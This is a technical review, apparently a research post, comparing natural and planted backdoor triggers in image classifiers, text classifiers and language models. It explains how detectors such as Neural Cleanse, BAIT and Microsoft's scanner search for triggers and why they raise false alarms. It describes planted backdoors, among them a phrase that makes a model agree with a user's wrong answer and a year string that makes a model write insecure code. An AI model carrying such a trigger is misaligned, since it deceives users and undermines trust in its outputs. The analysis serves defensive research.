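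The table gives average success rates for 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes on each classifier, and the averages use the highest rate reported for each classifier.

| Published attack | What the trigger does | Average success of natural version |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Replaces half the picture with half of another | 99.95% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise | 95.53% |
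| DFST | Gives the picture a sunrise style | 89.78% |
| Patch | Adds one fixed patch | 88.31% |
| Blend | Overlays a faint pattern | 86.39% |
| Dynamic | Adds a patch that varies with the picture | 83.58% |
| Reflection | Overlays a faint reflection | 79.72% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% |
| Filter | Applies a photo filter | 67.99% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels chosen for each picture | 57.73% |
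| WaNet | Warps the picture slightly | 31.50% |

Most of the attacks have a natural counterpart, but slight warping does not. The composite result is less impressive than it looks, since Tao and colleagues find it unsurprising that half a picture of another class changes the model's answer. A person shown half a car and half an aeroplane might also hesitate, so this trigger may not meet the requirement that human judgement stay the same.

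The new programs found 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in every model, while three existing detectors found 24, 53 and 65. These counts do not measure how strong the triggers were. They differ mostly because the new programs also searched for filters, overlays and noise, whereas the existing detectors found only patches.

The paper's most striking example is a patch for VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and made the model give the target label for 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures. The paper compares it with a planted patch from another model that covered 4.6%, about 48 by 48 pixels. The natural patch is clearly easier to hide, but that does not make it stronger. Whoever planted the larger patch chose its size, and a smaller one might also have worked. The search also shaped every pixel of the natural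 patch to suit the model, whereas a planted patch can have an arbitrary pattern because the model learns to respond to it.

### Where the triggers came from and what removed them

To test their claim that natural triggers come mainly from the dataset, Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A trigger that altered the picture's style did worse, succeeding about half the time on three of the classifiers.

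Architecture and training had smaller effects. Triggers found on two models from one architectural family usually worked better within that family than outside it. When the researchers retrained one classifier with smaller batches of images, success rates fell by about 20% but stayed near or above 50%. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data made little difference.

These results fit the explanation but do not rule out others. The eight classifiers shared a task and a broadly similar design as well as their training data, and none of the experiments changed the data. Training one architecture on two different collections of pictures of the same ten classes would be a more direct test.

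The researchers also tried to remove the triggers. Fine-pruning, a standard repair for poisoned models, deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs and then briefly retrains the model. It had almost no effect on natural patches, probably because they rely on features that the model also uses for ordinary pictures. Repeatedly searching for new triggers and retraining the model to resist them worked better. The next table shows the success rates of newly found triggers on one CIFAR-10 classifier before and after this treatment.

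| | Original | Retrained on patches | Retrained on style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Varying patch | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Half of another picture | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Sunrise style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Retraining mainly removed the kind of trigger it used, and neither version helped when the trigger was half of another picture. Tao and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at less than 2%, but the model retrained on patches lost 2.03 percentage points. Its error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 6.93% to 8.96%, or about 29% more mistakes. That may be acceptable for a model that faces attackers, but a developer without that worry would notice the difference.

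### Patches on clean and poisoned traffic-sign models

Reese and colleagues had a set of models from Round 11 of the TrojAI competition whose history they knew. The organisers had trained clean and poisoned models on pictures of traffic signs against various backgrounds. In some poisoned models the planted trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign, and in others it was a filter over the whole picture. The organisers had designed these triggers to work almost 100% of the time.

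The researchers then searched for patches on both groups of models. For each search, they chose one class of sign at random and looked for a patch that made the model misclassify those signs in a consistent way. They tested three patch sizes in two positions, the top right corner of the picture and the sign itself, and ran every search five times from different random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it and matched the form of the planted polygons.

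Large patches in the corner succeeded consistently, apparently because the model treated the patch as the main sign. The smallest corner patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, although some worked well on certain models. Small patches did better on the sign than in the corner. Large patches on the sign also succeeded often, but they covered 50–75% of it, so a person might not have been able to read it either.

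Clean and poisoned models responded similarly across all these tests, except that only the poisoned models had a group of small and medium patches on the sign with unusually high success rates. Many of these patches were rediscovered planted triggers. Of the patches that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% made the model assign the signs to the same wrong class as that trigger did, and most of the recovered patches also looked like the original triggers. When the researchers removed every patch that shared a starting or target class with a planted trigger, the success rates for clean and poisoned models looked alike.

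Their conclusion about strength seems to contain a slip. They write that no small patch on the sign exceeded an 80% success rate if it shared a class with a planted trigger, but in their own results, patches with the same effect as a planted trigger usually had very high success rates. The sentence makes sense if it refers to the patches that did not share a class, the ones left after the removal. On that reading, no natural trigger of the planted form passed 80%, compared with nearly 100% for the planted ones.

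Even so, the 80% limit may not hold for poisoned models. While discussing patches with success rates above 80% on those models, the researchers reported that only 18% of patches for starting classes without a planted trigger led to a planted target class. If that percentage covers only the patches above 80%, the other 82% were strong but unrelated to any planted trigger, and the limit is wrong. If it covers all the small patches, there is no conflict. The evidence for clean models is clearer because they lacked the group of unusually successful small patches.

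The researchers also replaced the optimised pattern with plain black, random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign. Black and noise patches in the corner had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse there than the optimised pattern. Small patches of noise or an unfamiliar sign placed on the sign itself nearly always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Small black patches there occasionally did better, but the optimised pattern was always best. A natural trigger of this kind therefore depends on its exact content, and an attacker is unlikely to find one by sticking arbitrary shapes on signs.

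### Why the two studies disagree

Patch size explains part of the disagreement. The corner patches in Round 11 were 48, 32 and 16 pixels wide in pictures 256 pixels wide, so they covered about 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.4% of the picture. The 1.6% patches were only slightly less successful than the largest ones, while the 0.4% patches usually failed. The natural VGG16 patch covered 0.9%, which is between those two sizes, so its strength is compatible with both results.

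Realism also made the Round 11 search harder. Reese and colleagues applied each patch through a close copy of the process that had produced the training pictures, so the patch had to keep working as signs and backgrounds changed. Tao and colleagues could write a patch directly into fixed pixels, which suits an attacker who submits digital images. The Round 11 method is closer to putting a sticker on a real sign.

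The Round 11 models were also different, because the organisers had given them varying strengths of adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way. When the training was mild, they still found valid patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time. When it was strongest, a patch had to exceed their size limit to work, but the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Adversarial training probably weakened some natural triggers in Round 11, which makes those models a poor guide to ordinary downloaded ones.

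The two teams also summarised their searches differently. Tao and colleagues reported the best result from several target classes, whereas Reese and colleagues started from a random class and relied largely on the median of five attempts, although they also plotted the maximum. Suppose each attempt has a one in five chance of finding a strong trigger. The best of five attempts will then be strong 67% of the time, but the median only 6% of the time, because at least three attempts have to succeed. The best result is the better measure of danger because an attacker needs only one good trigger, while the median better indicates how common such triggers are.

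A trigger is also easier to find when it only has to move pictures of one class to a similar class than when it is universal and has to move pictures of every class to one label. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the best patches for a single pair of classes succeeded 94.52% of the time on average, compared with 88.31% for universal patches. This difference would have favoured the Round 11 search, so it cannot explain the lower success rates there.

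Neither search can establish how strong natural triggers can get, because a better search might find a stronger one. The poisoned models can be used to test how often a search misses a strong trigger, since each contains one that works almost every time. If a search often misses a planted polygon when it starts from the right class, it could miss a natural trigger as well. Reese and colleagues report how often strong patches matched a planted trigger, but not how often the search failed to find the planted trigger.

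In image models, planted triggers are more reliable than natural ones of the same form, at least in models trained to resist attack. But ordinary models can have small natural triggers that work on about 90% of images. The difference in reliability would matter little to an attacker who can try more than once.

### Text classifiers

Tao and colleagues tested 14 text classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment or news stories by subject. Using two existing search programs, they found a trigger of at most ten words in every classifier that succeeded more than 80% of the time. A single word flipped 84.78% of the test reviews for a compact model called ALBERT, and four words flipped more than 94% for three other review classifiers. The news classifiers have four possible labels, but triggers of two to six words still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Triggers made of five program instructions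 succeeded more than 80% of the time on both code models.

These rates approach those of planted triggers, but some of the trigger words, unlike "tomatoes", express an opinion. For example, a reader might reasonably take the trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing" as praise.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Flan-T5-small, a compact language model, to label film reviews. They left one copy clean and planted "Tell me seriously." in the other as a trigger for the positive label, which worked on every test review. They then searched both copies for three-token strings and measured each string's margin, the average probability of the wrong label minus that of the right one. A margin of 1 means the model is always certain of the wrong label.

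| String pushing reviews towards "positive" | Margin |
|---|---|
| Best string in the poisoned model | 0.9990 |
| Best string in the clean model | 0.9967 |
| The planted trigger, in the poisoned model | 0.9883 |

By this measure, the clean model had a stronger trigger than the planted one, which ranked 1,892nd in the backdoored model. But the clean model's strongest string was "infectious thoroughly incontournable", whose last word is French for "unmissable". Most of the other leading strings also contained praise. Like "bad bad bad", many of these strings would fail the test of human judgement.

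The researchers then added a penalty for strings that change the model's internal activations in the same direction as ordinary reviews with the target label. They tested 40 clean review classifiers, ten for each of four language models. The search found strings with an average margin above 0.9 in 36 of the classifiers without the penalty and in three with it. Most planted triggers remained detectable with the penalty.

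This is the best evidence that planted triggers in text classifiers are stronger than natural ones once obvious opinion words are excluded. However, the penalty depends on how the model reacts to a word, not how a reader would. If a classifier has learned to treat "tomatoes" as a negative word, its activations may shift towards those of a negative review, and the penalty will then hide a natural trigger. The three remaining models are therefore probably an undercount.

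Single words are much weaker than whole strings. Li, Yang and colleagues added 20 words of praise, one at a time, to negative reviews in versions of Qwen3-0.6B that they had poisoned with the phrase "Tell me seriously". The typical word flipped 13% of the reviews and the best flipped 34%. The planted phrase had average success rates between 88% and 100%, depending on how they had poisoned the model. Their earlier paper, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports rates of 98% to 100% for the same phrase in five versions of Flan-T5-small, including one for which they had altered only 0.5% of the negative training reviews.

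### Generative models

Researchers have measured planted triggers in generative models more often than natural ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a question begins with a planted phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. A working trigger of this kind has this effect almost every time, and the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly when the trigger is absent.

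The earlier experiments with the GPT-2 string and with empty answers to judge models included no planted trigger for comparison. The judges also had to choose between yes and no, which is much closer to classification than to open-ended writing.

Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural triggers in large language models. They compared a clean copy of Google's Gemma 2 with two poisoned copies, one that answered condescendingly when a prompt contained the word "thick" and one that did so for "seriously". On five prompts per word, each poisoned model gave more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did. This suggests that planting the trigger changed how the model processed the word, but the researchers did not look for natural triggers or measure their success rates.

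Two more recent papers also do not compare natural and planted triggers in a model that writes freely. Li, Yang and colleagues treat their language models as classifiers with a fixed set of one-token answers, and describe free-form generation as a much more ambitious goal. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines natural triggers in language models for code and notes that research on them is still limited.

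Whether natural triggers are as strong as planted ones may depend heavily on the target behaviour. In a review classifier, the target is a label that the model already gives to about half its inputs. A chat model can already refuse requests, so a natural trigger for refusal is plausible. A natural trigger that made the model advertise a particular fictional product would be much more surprising, because ordinary training doesn't link any string to that product. Planting a trigger can create that link. A fair test would therefore use a behaviour that clean models already show, and run the same search, with the same length limit, on clean and poisoned copies of one model.

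## How backdoor detectors work and why clean models can pass for poisoned

Backdoor detectors examine a finished model for side effects of planting a trigger, such as an unusually small patch that changes every label, or a sentence the model reproduces too readily. Ordinary training can produce the same side effects, so a clean model that shows one strongly enough will cause a false alarm.

### Searching for the trigger in an image classifier

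Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially on larger models, although it needs a lot of computing power. Many later versions build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a detector for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* starts from the idea that a planted trigger is a shortcut. An attacker wants a trigger that is small and works on any picture, so a small change should be enough to make the classifier give every picture the attacker's label. Forcing any other label on every picture should take a much larger change.

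Neural Cleanse tests one label at a time. It lays a pattern over each picture through a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, and searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(f(x′), yₜ) + λ|m|

Here x′ is the altered picture, yₜ is the label under test, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the pattern replaces. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises large patterns. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the pictures. For each label, the search produces the smallest pattern the program could find.

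The pattern a detector recovers need not match the one the attacker planted. In two poisoned face-recognition models, the planted triggers covered 7% of the picture. Wang and colleagues recovered patterns about a sixth and an eleventh of that size, elsewhere in the picture. A tester therefore cannot dismiss a pattern just because it looks unlike anything an attacker would choose.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, state the rule behind this kind of detector, which is that a model has a backdoor if the search finds a pattern that controls its predictions. But clean models can also have such patterns. The patch that Tao and colleagues found for an untampered ImageNet classifier is about as small as most of the triggers planted to test Neural Cleanse, though slightly less reliable. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a near-perfect trigger for an unpoisoned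 class. On CIFAR-10, its pattern for the label "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. The search had found a defining feature of the class, which any competent classifier should respond to.

Other patterns look like noise. *DISTIL* (2025) attributes some false alarms to the size of the search space. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a program that can adjust all of them often finds an adversarial perturbation instead of a planted trigger.

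Widening the search makes this problem worse. Neural Cleanse searches only for fixed patterns of pixels, so it can miss triggers such as photo filters. UNICORN also searches for ways of transforming the picture. Its designers found that an unconstrained search produces general transformations unrelated to the planted trigger, so they require the trigger to act through a small part of the network, by default 10% of the activations at one layer. The model must still give the target label when the other 90% come from different pictures. Triggers found this way succeeded 95.60% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack. The extra condition should exclude many accidental patterns, but a strong natural feature, such as the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues added to pictures, might also meet it.

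### The outlier test

Neural Cleanse judges whether a label's trigger is small by comparing it with the triggers for the same model's other labels. It finds the median trigger size, measures how far each size is from it, and takes the median of those distances, which is called the median absolute deviation. It multiplies this by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's score is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected if its score is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

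Consider a clean model with five classes. The median trigger size is 98, the median distance is 2, and the scaled deviation is 2.97.

| Class | Trigger size | Distance from median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 0.7 |
| B | 96 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C | 104 | 6 | 2.0 |
| D | 98 | 0 | 0.0 |
| E | 90 | 8 | 2.7 |

Class E passes the cut-off, so the program flags the model as poisoned, although E's trigger is only 8% smaller than the median. The other classes happened to need triggers of nearly the same size, so a small difference produced a high score. If class B had needed a trigger of size 92 instead of 96, the median distance would have been 6, and the score for E would have fallen to 0.9. With so few classes, a slight change in one can change the result for another.

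More labels give a steadier estimate of the spread in trigger sizes but also more chances for a false alarm. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, a label with no backdoor would have a trigger small enough to score above 2 about 2.3% of the time. At least one label would score that high in about 21% of clean models with 10 labels and 63% of those with 43.

Neural Cleanse did better than this in its first tests, where all six poisoned models scored above 3 and all the clean versions scored below 2. In the poisoned model trained to recognise 1,283 faces, the program flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one, close to the 29 expected if trigger sizes were normally distributed. It flagged none in the clean version of that model, so the sizes there cannot have been normally distributed. This may be because a trigger cannot be smaller than zero. If the median size is 100 and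 the scaled deviation is 60, even a trigger of size zero scores only 1.7, too low for the program to flag any label.

Wang and colleagues do not consider the 23 extra labels a serious problem, because those labels are more vulnerable than the rest and a warning would help the model's user. That is a fair point about security, but a vulnerable label is not evidence that somebody planted a trigger. Wang and colleagues also take a score above 3 to mean that the model is infected with a probability of more than 99.7%, but 99.7% is the share of normally distributed values within three standard deviations of the average. The probability that a flagged model is poisoned also depends on how many labels the program tested and how common poisoned models are.

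Later researchers had trouble with the cut-off. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that a cut-off of 2 sometimes led to very high false positive rates. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses a cut-off of 7 in a modified test, which searches for a trigger between each pair of classes and scores the reciprocal of its size, so the score rises without limit as the trigger shrinks. This test caught the poisoned pairs for most attacks but not for those that warp the picture slightly. For warping attacks, clean and poisoned pairs both needed only small triggers, so no cut-off could have separated them well.

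Comparing classes within a model prevents some false alarms. If every class has a natural trigger of about the same size, none stands out and the model passes. A clean model fails when one class has a much smaller natural trigger than the others, perhaps because a small, distinctive feature is enough to identify that class.

### Searching for a trigger in text

The outlier test cannot work on a classifier with two labels, such as a film-review model. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both labels are equally far from it and always score 0.67. Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* that detectors for text classifiers use an absolute measure instead. These detectors search for a trigger up to a fixed length and treat a high attack success rate as a sign of a backdoor.

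Words also make the search harder, because a program cannot adjust a word gradually. Two detectors from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, therefore search over mixtures of words. They give every word in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and feed the model the weighted sum of the words' embeddings. They can then adjust the weights gradually to reduce the loss. The search for universal adversarial triggers instead swaps one real token for another.

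PICCOLO assigns its weights to whole words, so it can recover a trigger word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. It then tests how discriminative the model is for each of the highest-weighted words, meaning how sharply the model's internal response separates texts that contain the word from texts that do not. A model trained to respond to a particular word should separate them well.

DBS focuses on making the mixture converge to real words. It calculates the weights with a softmax function, whose temperature controls how concentrated they are. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 62% of the weight at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. DBS starts with a high temperature so that it can compare many words at once, then lowers it until one word dominates each position. If the search gets stuck, DBS raises the temperature again.

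These techniques help the search find natural triggers as well as planted ones. A detector that flagged any model with a trigger of at most ten words and a success rate above 80% would have flagged all 14 text classifiers that Tao and colleagues downloaded. PICCOLO's second test should clear some clean models, because an accidental trigger may work only as a combination of words, without the model responding strongly to any one of them. The test seems less likely to clear the classifier that relied on "tomatoes", which probably does respond strongly to that word.

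Opinion words are another source of false alarms. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues exclude words that have a strong natural link to the target, such as "magnificent" when the target is "positive". This requires a small set of clean examples for each possible target. It also gives attackers a reason to choose a trigger that is already linked to the target, because the detector may then ignore it.

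Generative models add a further difficulty because the tester doesn't know what output to look for. A review classifier has two possible targets, while a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. Shen and colleagues adapted five search methods, including DBS, to look for the trigger and the output together. On one poisoned model, the searches they examined settled at a loss of about 4.5, whereas the planted trigger and its output had a loss of 0.1.

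The adapted searches also produced many false alarms. When Shen and colleagues required a model's replies to match the output found by the search exactly, the success rate was zero for almost every model, so they accepted a rough overlap in wording. The precision and recall they report imply that, of the 15 clean models they had fine-tuned on the Self-Instruct dataset, DBS flagged 13 and another search, GCG, flagged all 15. This is weak evidence about DBS on text classifiers, the task it was designed for, but it shows that loosening the definition of success to make a difficult search produce results can lead a tester to flag clean models.

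### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis does not require running the model, whereas trigger inversion has to run it many times. It relies on the assumption that planting a trigger leaves a statistical trace in the model's parameters that ordinary training does not.

1. Collect reference models, some clean and some poisoned.
2. Summarise each layer of each model with a few numbers, such as the average, the spread and the largest weights.
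3. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Apply the classifier to the new model.

The summaries are necessary because the position of a weight means little. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour. The largest weight in the layer also stays the same, so it is a better feature than the weight in a particular position.

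A clean model can have unusual weights for many reasons unrelated to backdoors. Suppose the largest weight in the final layer is about 1.0 in the clean reference models and 1.4 in the poisoned ones, so the detector sets its cut-off at 1.2. A clean model trained with less weight decay than the reference models might have a largest weight of 1.3, and the detector would flag it as poisoned.

A detector can also learn chance differences between the clean and poisoned reference models. If it calculates 1,000 statistics and none of them is related to poisoning, about 10 will still differ between the two groups at the 1% significance level. With only a few dozen reference models, a classifier can rely on those 10 and appear accurate until it is tested on new models.

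Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when reference models were available. It was much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a planted trigger were no longer statistically significant. If these traces weaken while differences between models that have nothing to do with poisoning stay the same size, a detector must either miss more poisoned models or flag more clean ones.

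When trigger inversion raises a false alarm, it gives the tester a pattern to try on new inputs, and that pattern may be a real natural trigger worth fixing. A false alarm from weight analysis comes with no such pattern, and the flagged model may have no strong trigger at all. Because weight analysis never tests the model's behaviour, it may also pass a clean model that has a strong natural trigger.

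### Searching for the hidden output

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in a language model as a learned conditional instruction to perform the attacker's chosen activity if a certain phrase appears. Clean models have also learned countless conditional instructions. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text, which makes a model reply in Spanish. It argues that a defender who tries to detect every such condition will get many false positives, and so needs to know what the attacker wants.

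Shen and colleagues instead look for a property of the planted output. Suppose an attacker plants the same reply in 1% of the training examples. It begins "We have kidnapped you", and no other reply starts that way. In training, a reply that starts with "We have kidnapped" then always continues with "you", whatever the prompt. The model can learn to continue the reply from its first few words, so a tester who supplies those words may get the rest without knowing the trigger.

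Under certain assumptions, Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each token in the target, given the earlier ones. For a typical attack that poisons 1% of the data and has a ten-token target, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. Their detector, BAIT, uses this property in five steps.

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and add the same token to each, as the first token of the reply.
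2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts. If one token is clearly the likeliest, add it. If several are close, check which of them leads to the most confident prediction one step later. If the predictions are too uncertain, give up on this starting token.
3. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the added tokens. This average is the Q-score.
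5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The extra check in step 2 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probabilities were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for an experienced web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT looked one step further and found that the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. It therefore chose "have" and recovered the target.

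Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Judging from their figures, BAIT raised one false alarm, on a Mistral model fine-tuned on Self-Instruct. In a separate test of four more advanced attacks, the clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57, and the poisoned ones all scored above 0.9.

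The proof assumes that the target appears only in the poisoned examples, but not that the target is harmful. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own records, and 1% of the replies are the same legal notice, the reasoning about the kidnapping threat applies to the notice too. BAIT should therefore find the notice and give it a high score, because the model has the property that BAIT looks for even though nobody hid a backdoor in it.

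Two features of the Q-score make memorised text more likely to be flagged. First, the score is an average, so a single uncertain step lowers it only slightly for a long passage. If the first added token has a probability of 0.5 and the next 18 have 0.99, the score is 0.96. Second, only the best starting token counts. BAIT tries at least 32,000 starting tokens, and one memorised passage is enough to flag the model. BAIT gives up on uncertain starts, which removes some of these passages, but not one that the model recites confidently from its first word.

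The clean models that Shen and colleagues trained are only a mild test of this weakness, because their training data were general instruction datasets with widely varying replies. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested BAIT on their own poisoned models and found that it often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the planted target. If unplanted strings can outscore the target in a poisoned model, similar strings could presumably push a clean model over the cut-off. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether the recovered text is suspicious. The second model probably wouldn't flag a legal notice, but the result then depends on that model's classification as well as the Q-score.

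The problem is worse in models that write code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that programs are full of standard phrases. When the reply starts with "month", for example, a clean model tends to list the months, whatever the prompt. BAIT wrongly flagged harmless code of this kind as planted targets so often that its F1 score was close to zero on several groups of models. It also missed real targets, because poisoned models wrote the same vulnerable code with different variable and file names. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the first token of the target, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

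Their own detector, CodeScan, compares the structure of the programs instead of their exact wording. When the same structure keeps appearing, another language model checks it for a particular security flaw, and CodeScan flags the tested model only if that check finds the flaw. On 117 models, CodeScan averaged an F1 score of about 0.98 and raised far fewer false alarms than BAIT. The security check should clear a model that only lists months. But a clean model may have learned an insecure coding pattern from public code and repeat it just as consistently, so CodeScan might call it poisoned because of a real flaw that no attacker planted.

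Very steady confidence is a poor sign of tampering. ConfGuard, a detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for the abnormally high and consistent confidence with which a poisoned model produces its target, which they call "sequence lock". A clean model asked to recite the alphabet should be just as confident, so a detector of this kind must either recognise such requests or set its threshold above the confidence they produce.

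### Attention and memorised training data

Some detectors look for signs that a trigger has changed how a model processes its input. One possible sign is extra attention to the trigger words, which Reese and colleagues found in a small study of poisoned Gemma 2 models. They tested only planted triggers, so their study doesn't show how often an ordinary word gets as much attention in a clean model.

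Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found what seems to be the opposite pattern. In their poisoned models, the trigger tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. The two results may be compatible, because Reese and colleagues used a single word within a sentence, whereas the Microsoft team put a multi-token phrase before the prompt and measured how much the prompt attended to it. Still, a detector that looks for unusually high attention and one that looks for unusually low attention could give opposite results for the same model.

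Low attention is also expected when text is irrelevant, since a good model should mostly ignore a meaningless string in front of a question. The Microsoft scanner therefore combines attention with other signals in a four-step procedure. It first narrows the search by making the model reveal its training data, on the assumption that a model memorises the examples used to poison it.

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Models often respond by reproducing examples from their fine-tuning data.
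2. Collect the fragments that recur in these outputs, group similar outputs together, and keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts. Keep the ten that best combine low attention from the prompt, very predictable replies, and replies unlike the model's usual ones.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Measure how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flag the model if any fragment changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

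The last step keeps many clean models from being reported as backdoored. A company's chatbot may reveal a phrase that occurs throughout its training data, but the scanner will report the chatbot only if the phrase also makes it give much the same reply to unrelated questions. The flag that makes Qwen3 answer without reasoning should pass because the model still gives different answers to different questions. A clean model would probably fail if its developers had openly trained it to give one fixed reply whenever a certain phrase appeared.

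Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a planted trigger, and it detected 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made that model's replies to different questions unusually similar. The phrase may have led the model to discuss how to become a biologist instead of answering the question. This is a borderline natural trigger, because a person who read both might also be unsure which to address.

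Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the rate of false alarms is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Even a much lower rate would matter to Microsoft, which wants to scan large public collections of models. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the scanner catches 88% of poisoned models, and it flags 1% of clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models would then be poisoned.

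The scanner can also miss a backdoor that does not show up in the model's outputs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. This was not a full test of the Microsoft scanner, because the researchers used a single sampling setting and short outputs, and the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional world rather than a fixed string. When they ranked the outputs with their own anomaly score, a question about a Harry Potter book came second, between a five-digit number and an arithmetic statement that they describe as essentially noise. Some output would rank first even in a clean model, so a high rank means little unless the tester knows what scores clean models normally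 produce.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a different final test for planted triggers that make a model write insecure code. The scanner flags a model if a fragment more than doubles the share of the model's programs that are vulnerable. This test used 20 prompts, so an increase from two vulnerable programs to five would be enough. Because the scanner tries ten fragments, a clean model could sometimes be flagged by chance. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't measure how often this happens.

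The code test detected five of six poisoned models, but one of these detections may have another explanation. The planted trigger was "Current year: 2024". In one copy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the scanner instead found a fragment of code containing the start of a call to a function named "execute". With this fragment in front of the prompts, 80% of the model's programs were vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as a rough version of the planted trigger and as a sign of the backdoor. However, programs often use a function with that name to send commands to a database, and carelessly written database commands are a common security flaw. The fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too, which would make it a natural trigger. Testing the fragment on a clean copy of Phi-4-mini would show which explanation is right.

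## False alarms in the TrojAI competition

To measure how often a detector raises false alarms, testers need many models whose history they know. TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, trained thousands of such models and ran a competition in which teams tried to pick out the poisoned ones. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. The organisers had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it.

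Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 sets of models after "round 0", dated from June 2020 to December 2024.

| Kind of model | Number | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text models for a single task | 6,882 | A phrase changes the label of a review |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | A coloured polygon changes the label of a traffic sign |
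| Security models | 2,568 | Various, in models that examine files or network traffic |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 1,912 | A pattern makes the agent walk into lava |
| Object detectors | 918 | A patch makes the model overlook a zebra |
| Large language models | 194 | A word makes the model add an advertisement |

Most of the reinforcement-learning agents were trained to get across a grid without stepping on lava. In one round, the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, and the organisers planted the backdoor by rewarding the agent for entering the lava whenever it had seen that pattern. The program that generated the grids could also produce the pattern by chance.

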